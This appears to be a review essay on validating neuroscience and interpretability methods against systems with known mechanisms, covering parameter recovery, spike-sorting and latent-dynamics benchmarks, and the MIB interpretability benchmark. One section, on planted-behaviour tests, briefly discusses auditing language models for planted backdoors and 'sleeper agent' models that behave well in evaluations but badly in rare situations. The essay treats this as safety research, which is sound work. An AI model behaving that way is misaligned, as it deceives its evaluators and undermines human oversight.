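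Deliberately breaking the method's assumptions, one at a time and by increasing amounts, is even more informative. In the made-up genetics example, the false positive rate is 5 per cent for ten independent populations, 11 per cent if they form five closely related pairs, and 17 per cent if they form two families of five. A geneticist who can estimate how closely the real populations are related can then tell roughly which figure applies. Lotterhos and colleagues also recommend simulating data in which the effect is absent but the samples depend on one another as they do in the real data.

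The comparison should include a simple program that exploits only an accidental clue. Reisach and colleagues suggest reporting varsortability and including sortnregress, a program of this kind, in future benchmarks. For planted behaviours, the equivalent check is whether an agent can identify the behaviour from unrelated text. If it can, Minder and colleagues advise mixing as much ordinary text into the training data as possible without losing the behaviour.

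Developers also need to hold out some test data while they build a method. MountainSort4 did best on the hand-sorted recordings in SpikeForest, which its developers had used to build it, and IronClust's developers had access to SpikeForest's data for much of their work. The SpikeForest team thinks it would be hard to overfit 650 varied recordings by adjusting a few dozen settings. That is reasonable for a collection that large, but many test systems have only a handful of cases.

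A simulation should match the target system in the properties that seem to affect errors. For spike sorting in awake animals, these include drift, bursts and overlapping spikes. Hybrid recordings avoid the need to simulate most of these properties. *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data* creates them by adding spikes with known times and shapes to a real recording, which keeps its noise, drift and correlations between cells. The pipeline adds only a few artificial neurons at a time, because too many would change the properties of the real recording, so researchers may have to repeat the test many times to detect a difference between two spike-sorting programs.

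## What became standard practice after the microprocessor study

Researchers in both fields have built many test systems since 2017, but few seem to have done so because of the microprocessor study. Some of the practices are older than the study, and the people who introduced the later ones mostly gave other reasons. The closest thing to a general rule comes from modelling human choices, and it involves an easier test than the one Jonas and Kording had in mind.

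### What already existed

Neuroscientists were making simulated benchmarks almost a decade before the study. Einevoll and colleagues list several. In 2008, one team simulated data to test methods for detecting synfire chains, in which each group of neurons fires together and triggers the next. Another team simulated data to test methods that use field potentials to estimate where currents enter and leave cells. A benchmark for spike sorting followed in 2015, and SpikeForest later continued that work.

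The general demand for validation also predates the microprocessor study. When Einevoll and colleagues called in 2019 for testing connectivity methods on simulated data, they cited a 2012 publication by Denker and colleagues and did not mention the microprocessor. Hagen and colleagues list validating analysis methods among the uses of their simulation software, along with comparing candidate models with experiments. Their software is a shared tool, and its use is voluntary.

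These benchmarks test fairly narrow claims, such as where a current flows or which cell produced a spike. Jonas and Kording instead applied a set of standard methods to a device with a known purpose and algorithm, to see whether the methods would explain how it computes. Such tests were much rarer in 2017, and still are in neuroscience.

### Parameter recovery as a norm

Psychologists and neuroscientists who model people's choices have come closest to making known-answer tests routine. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, which Robert Wilson and Anne Collins published in 2019, calls parameter recovery "a crucial part of any model-based analysis". It asks for the same kind of check on model comparisons.

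Wilson and Collins want researchers to test parameter recovery in simulations before they read much into their fitted values, though they may fit real data first. Those who have already fitted their data should simulate with parameters in the range they found, because good recovery outside that range is of little use to them and poor recovery there may not matter.

The same procedure can help researchers plan an experiment. Suppose a team expects patients to learn more slowly than healthy volunteers. It can simulate both groups with the expected difference, fit the model to the simulated choices and run the planned statistical test. If the test detects the difference in only 60 of 100 simulated experiments, the real experiment would have about 60 per cent power, even if the model is correct. The team could then add participants or trials before testing anyone.

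Wilson and Collins ask for these checks even if the model is well established. They write that many published models have never been validated systematically, and that a model that worked in one experiment may work less well with a different task or population.

The rule doesn't come from the microprocessor study. The guide cites a 2018 paper by Kording and others on the goals of modelling, but not that study. For parameter recovery, it cites a 2011 paper, and its reference list includes a 2014 paper with the term in its title. *Autistic traits, but not schizotypy, predict increased weighting of sensory information* (2018) described the procedure as "recommended as an essential step" in computational modelling a year before the guide appeared.

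Other papers show how researchers apply the rule. *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer* cites "current best practices recommendations" as the reason for its checks. It generated 120 data sets from each of two models. The correlation between true and recovered values was 0.75 for one model's single parameter and above 0.9 for every parameter of the other. Model comparison identified the correct model for 104 of the 120 data sets from one model and 101 from the other, an error rate of about one in seven. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* simulated 200 people doing the experiment's task and concluded that the strong recovery justified using the model on real data.

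A few papers are not enough to establish how common the practice is. In these papers, some authors treat recovery as something readers will expect, and they cite published advice rather than a journal's rule as their reason.

Parameter recovery is also an easy test to pass because the simulated data satisfy all of the method's assumptions, whereas Jonas and Kording wanted test systems that break many of them. The practice probably spread partly because these simulations take little work. A researcher who has written down a model can simulate data from it in an afternoon, but somebody has to build a test system with a different mechanism.

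### From real recordings to simulated dynamics

Researchers who infer latent states from spikes set up a shared benchmark in 2021, but it had no ground truth. Pei, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Latents Benchmark '21*, complained that developers were testing their methods on different data and reporting different scores, or different versions of the same score. They collected four sets of recordings from monkeys:

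| Brain area | Task | Neurons | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor and premotor cortex | Reaching through a virtual maze | 182 | 2,869 |
| Motor cortex | Reaching to a series of random targets | 130 | 1,351 |
| Somatosensory cortex | Reaching, with an unexpected bump to the arm in half the trials | 65 | 462 |
| Dorsomedial frontal cortex | Reproducing a time interval | 54 | 1,289 |

In the maze task, activity during a reach is largely predictable from the activity just before it. But a bump to the arm can't be predicted from earlier activity, so a good model has to infer that an outside input has arrived.

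The main score, co-smoothing, measures how well a method predicts the firing rates of some neurons in the test trials from the spikes of the others. The organisers keep the activity of the neurons to be predicted on their own server so that developers can't adjust their methods to it. Secondary scores measure how well a method predicts later activity, the animal's behaviour and the average response to each condition.

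Pei and colleagues chose co-smoothing as the score because models with very different structures can all seem correct, and they wanted to compare such models without favouring any of them. This is reasonable for a real brain, whose latent states nobody knows. But co-smoothing is still a measure of fit, and Genkin and Engel's simulations had shown a year earlier that a model can gain spurious dynamics while its predictions for new data hardly change.

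Some of the same researchers later turned to simulations. Chethan Pandarinath, the benchmark's corresponding author, co-wrote the 2022 study that introduced State *R*², which compares inferred latent states with true ones. Members of the 2021 team also worked on the toolkit for inferred dynamics, which uses trained artificial networks as its test systems. In 2021, Pei and colleagues had compared the aim of latent variable models to reverse engineering an artificial network.

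The two kinds of shared benchmark work best together. The recordings show which methods can predict the activity of real neurons, and the simulations show whether those methods also find the right dynamics. Pei and colleagues don't mention the microprocessor when they explain why the field needs a benchmark, so the later move to simulated systems looks more like a response to problems within this line of research than a delayed response to Jonas and Kording.

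### The Brain Emulation Challenge

One project does cite the microprocessor study when explaining its purpose. The Carboncopies Foundation's *The Brain Emulation Challenge* describes a competition that the non-profit presented at the Society for Neuroscience's 2025 meeting. The foundation wants to help researchers reconstruct working brain circuits from detailed images of brain tissue, and eventually to emulate whole brains in software.

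The organisers grow artificial neurons in a simulator, connect them into a circuit with a known function and generate the data that instruments would have recorded, including electron microscope images. Entrants receive the data and try to rebuild the circuit. The organisers state the simplifications in each data set, and the data sets gradually become more realistic. Carboncopies compares this progression to training a computer vision system on letters and numbers before giving it rotated or partly hidden objects.

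The organisers plan to score reconstructions in three ways. Structural similarity compares the reconstructed circuit with the original, behavioural success measures whether it performs the original's function, and dynamic similarity compares the activity of the two. All three are useful because a reconstruction can do well on one and badly on another. For example, an entrant might find every connection but get their strengths wrong, so that the circuit looks right but doesn't work. Another might build a circuit that gives the right outputs using different wiring, as the two XOR networks do.

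Carboncopies' description of the challenge doesn't yet include formulas for these scores or any results. The challenge also tests a different kind of method from those in the microprocessor study. Jonas and Kording started with the chip's complete wiring diagram and asked what standard analyses would reveal about the chip, whereas entrants in this challenge have to recover the wiring and make the circuit work. Carboncopies cites the study as a criticism of neuroscience's reliance on correlations, and uses that criticism to argue for reconstructing circuits. It gives a separate reason for using simulated tissue, which is that no brain is known well enough to serve as a reference.

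### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The best-known shared benchmark for interpretability methods, *MIB*, appeared in 2025. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding the variables a network uses. Most of it runs on four language models whose true mechanisms are unknown.

In the circuit track, a method ranks a model's connections by importance for a task, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The benchmark then builds circuits of different sizes from the highest-ranked connections and measures their faithfulness. Let *m* be the strength of a network's preference between two answers. For a circuit *C*, the whole network *N* and a network ∅ in which every component has been replaced,

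*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)).

The score is 1 if the circuit has the same preference as the whole network. Because the result depends on circuit size, *MIB* averages over sizes in two ways. If *Cₖ* is the circuit that keeps a fraction *k* of the connections, then

CPR = ∫ *f*(*Cₖ*) d*k*, and CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*Cₖ*)| d*k*.

If *f* is 0.5 for circuits with under 10 per cent of the connections and 1.5 for larger ones, the CPR is 1.4 and the CMD is 0.5. A method whose circuits all matched the network exactly would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. The less accurate circuits therefore get the higher CPR, because leaving out components that work against the right answer raises *f*. In practice, one method reached a CPR of 3.2 on the language model Gemma-2. *MIB* treats the two scores as suited to different questions, and recommends the CMD to researchers who want to explain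 the whole algorithm.

Many of the methods estimate what would happen if a connection carried its value from a contrasting prompt. Exact edge patching makes the change and measures the result, which takes a separate run for every connection. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster. It multiplies the difference between the two values by the slope of the output at the original value. This works badly if the output has levelled off. For example, if the output equals *x* up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger *x*, changing *x* from 3 to 0 lowers the output by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. A variant called EAP-IG averages the slope over several points between the two values. With five evenly spaced points (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3), the average slope is 0.2, so EAP-IG estimates a drop of 0.6, which is much closer to the true drop of 1.

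The version of EAP-IG that varies the inputs did best on average. Methods that select whole components did worse than methods that select connections, partly because selecting a component also includes all its outgoing connections.

These results show how well circuits imitate language models. To measure how well methods recover a known circuit, *MIB* includes one small network trained to contain such a circuit for the name-completion task, using an approach based on *InterpBench*. The recovery score, AUROC, is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen real connection above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing should give about 0.5. The table compares this score with the CMD for the same task in GPT-2 small.

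| Method | AUROC on the known circuit (higher is better) | CMD on GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, varying activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP, replacing with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP, replacing with values from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, varying inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |

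Exact edge patching had the best CMD on GPT-2 small but the worst AUROC for recovering the known circuit. EAP with averages had the second-best AUROC but a poor CMD. Across the ten methods that *MIB* tested on both networks, the two rankings correlate at about zero, or about 0.35 without exact edge patching.

CMD may still be useful. The two columns come from different networks, and a method may suit one better than the other. There is only one known circuit, and the random ranking scored 0.44, so chance can move the AUROC noticeably. *MIB* also ran exact edge patching on fewer examples because that method is slow. But a researcher can't assume from these results that a method with a good CMD finds the right connections. A larger set of known circuits would help settle the question.

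### Variables that may not be there

The second track of *MIB* tests methods on language models whose mechanisms are not known. It starts with a hypothesis about the steps a model follows and scores how well a method can find where the model stores one of the variables in that hypothesis.

One hypothesis is that models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so the carry is 1. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If a method has found the carry, replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

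Distributed alignment search did best overall, which is not surprising because it is the only method in the comparison that uses the hypothesis to learn its features. Liu and Chen's planted pathways also show that the search can produce the predicted answers by a route the model doesn't normally use. Features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were generally no better than individual neurons. On multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2, the search located the position of the right answer with an average score of 77 per cent, compared with 63 for neurons and 51 for SAE features.

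Every method did badly on the carry variable. Results were at chance in Gemma-2, and in Llama-3.1 the search's best layer scored 65 per cent, compared with 45 for swapping the entire set of activations. *MIB* acknowledges that these models may not have a carry variable, so the methods may have missed it or there may have been nothing to find. If a network were known to carry the one, a low score would clearly count against the method.

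### How many people use it

*MIB* is a shared benchmark with public leaderboards and private test data. Its stated aim is to find out whether new interpretability methods are better than old ones. The paper's main text doesn't mention the microprocessor study. The International Conference on Machine Learning published it, but that doesn't require anyone to use the benchmark.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on the benchmark. Four teams entered ten methods. Some of the best circuit results came from averaging the scores of several existing methods or from discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data.

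The gains on CMD were mostly small, partly because there was little room for improvement. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, for example, the best score fell from 0.05 to 0.04. None of the new methods in the results table has a score for the known circuit. Arad and colleagues therefore show that the entrants' circuits reproduce the behavior of language models well, but not whether the new methods recover a mechanism better.

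Running the tests is also harder than it should be. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) complain that most methods come with their own code and file formats, so researchers have to write new software to compare them. Their library gives 13 discovery methods a common interface. It labels six "stable" because they have been tried on four families of language models, and the other seven "research" because they have been checked only on the name-completion task in GPT-2. A method can therefore be labeled "stable" without ever recovering a known circuit. Seth and colleagues intend the labels to show how widely a method has been tried, but a user could easily take "stable" to mean that its circuits are correct.

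### Tests with planted behaviours

In 2025 and 2026, several teams tested interpretability tools on language models with planted behaviours. These tests mostly measure whether an investigator can work out what a model was trained to do, and rarely whether the investigator finds the components that produce the behaviour.

Minder and colleagues, for example, graded an agent's description of the training, while *Pando* scores an agent's predictions with and without an interpretability tool. Barez and colleagues, in their survey of interpretability, propose a measure like *Pando*'s for people:

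explanation utility = *P*(correct prediction with the explanation) − *P*(correct prediction without it).

The subtraction is important because an investigator can often learn a lot just by talking to the model. If agents predict 70 per cent of decisions correctly with a tool and 68 per cent without it, the tool has added only 2 percentage points. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, gave investigating agents no clear advantage.

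Tests of this kind also need negative controls. Barez and colleagues name recall as a priority for auditing, which includes searching for planted backdoors, but an auditor who reported a backdoor in every model would have perfect recall.

Researchers run these tests mainly for AI safety, to learn whether an audit would catch a model that behaves well in ordinary evaluations but badly in some rare situation. In 2024, researchers had already planted such behaviour in "sleeper agent" models, and a follow-up study that year detected it from the models' activations. Detecting the behaviour may be enough for an auditor, but testing whether a tool can explain a mechanism requires a network with a planted algorithm, such as those from Tracr or *InterpBench*.

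### No accepted standard in interpretability

Barez and colleagues conclude that interpretability still lacks widely accepted standards for benchmarks and evaluation. They describe papers that report only favourable examples or leave out simple comparisons, such as random activations. Researchers also use different measures to judge methods with overlapping uses. SAEs, circuits and steering vectors (directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour) can all influence what a model writes, but researchers usually judge SAEs by reconstruction, circuits by faithfulness and steering vectors by change in behaviour.

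The survey proposes five dimensions for evaluating any method:

| Dimension | What researchers would measure |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether importance scores match the effects of interventions |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the explanation covers |
| Stability | Whether the result survives a new random seed, changed settings or reworded prompts |
| Causal validity | Whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour |
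| Human interpretability | Whether people can use the explanation to predict or repair the model |

The framework is practical because researchers can measure all five on the target system, but none of the five is agreement with a known mechanism. In the instructions for checking attributions, "ground-truth" means the measured effects of interventions on the model under study. Comparing an importance score with those effects is a useful check, but it doesn't show that the method has found the right mechanism, since several explanations can predict the same effects.

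Barez and colleagues mention synthetic tasks with known circuits and toy models with known mechanisms as possible future benchmarks. Such systems already exist, but researchers have not agreed to use them. The survey also leaves open whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth.

A toy model may be a poor test of an analysis method if people had to work out the model's mechanism themselves. In 2023, researchers explained how small networks learn the operations of mathematical groups, which are sets with a rule for combining their members. A 2024 paper argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, a third team found both explanations incomplete and offered a broader one. A developer who had tested a method against the 2023 explanation might have marked correct answers as wrong. Compiling a known program into a network avoids this problem because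 the developer knows the mechanism from the start.

### What is required

The practices differ in how much they ask of researchers and in their connection to the microprocessor study.

| Practice | Status | Does it have a known mechanism? | Connection to the 2017 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated recordings | Shared tools, with a call for general use | Yes, but usually no known algorithm | Began earlier |
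| Parameter and model recovery | Recommendation that some authors treat as routine | Yes, the model being fitted | Founding guide doesn't cite it |
| Neural Latents Benchmark | Shared tool | No | Not part of its stated motivation |
| Brain Emulation Challenge | Voluntary competition | Yes | Cites it as a criticism of correlational methods |
| *MIB* | Shared tool and voluntary competition | Only for one small network | Main text doesn't mention it |
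| Planted-behaviour tests | Research tools | Only the behaviour | Motive comes mainly from AI safety |
| The survey's five dimensions | Recommendation | No | Responds to incompatible scores in interpretability |

None of these projects reports that a journal or conference rejects papers whose methods haven't passed a test on a known system. The leaderboards' rules apply only to people who enter. Individual reviewers may well ask for parameter recovery, and they can cite a published guide when they do. A reviewer who wanted a circuit-finding method tested on a known circuit could suggest suitable networks but would have no agreed standard to cite.

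The most direct successor to the study's recommendation, Lindsay's proposal to test neuroscience's tools on artificial networks, is a recommendation too.

### The microprocessor as a regular test

Jonas and Kording hoped the microprocessor would become "a sieve for ideas" about the brain, but there is little sign that it has. None of the benchmarks above includes the 6502 or any other chip. In 2021, Pei and colleagues reviewed the existing benchmarks in computational neuroscience and listed tests for extracting spikes, predicting the activity of single neurons, decoding behaviour and comparing artificial networks with the brain, but no test on a processor. Researchers have used the chip as a demonstration at least twice, in the 2017 study and in the earlier work on cell types.

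One obstacle is that the microprocessor study provides no way to score a method. Jonas and Kording made a striking comparison but didn't specify what results their analyses should have produced, so a developer who tried a new method on the chip would have to decide what counted as success. With *MIB*, a developer can submit a circuit and get back a score that others can try to beat.

Some of the leading interpretability methods also wouldn't work on the simulated microprocessor. EAP and its variants measure how much the output changes when an internal value changes slightly, but the simulated transistors are either on or off, so a slight change usually has no effect. Exact patching could work, since a researcher can copy a wire's state from one run of the chip to another. But a compiled or trained transformer works with both kinds of method, has attention heads and layers like those of the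 target system, and has a known circuit.

Neuroscientists have fewer technical reasons not to test their methods on a microprocessor. The 2017 study showed that methods that take spikes as input can also be applied to transistor switching. A benchmark would need programs that each exercise one operation, a fixed definition of a spike, and a published list of the chip's modules, their connections and the signals they carry, most of which engineers already know.
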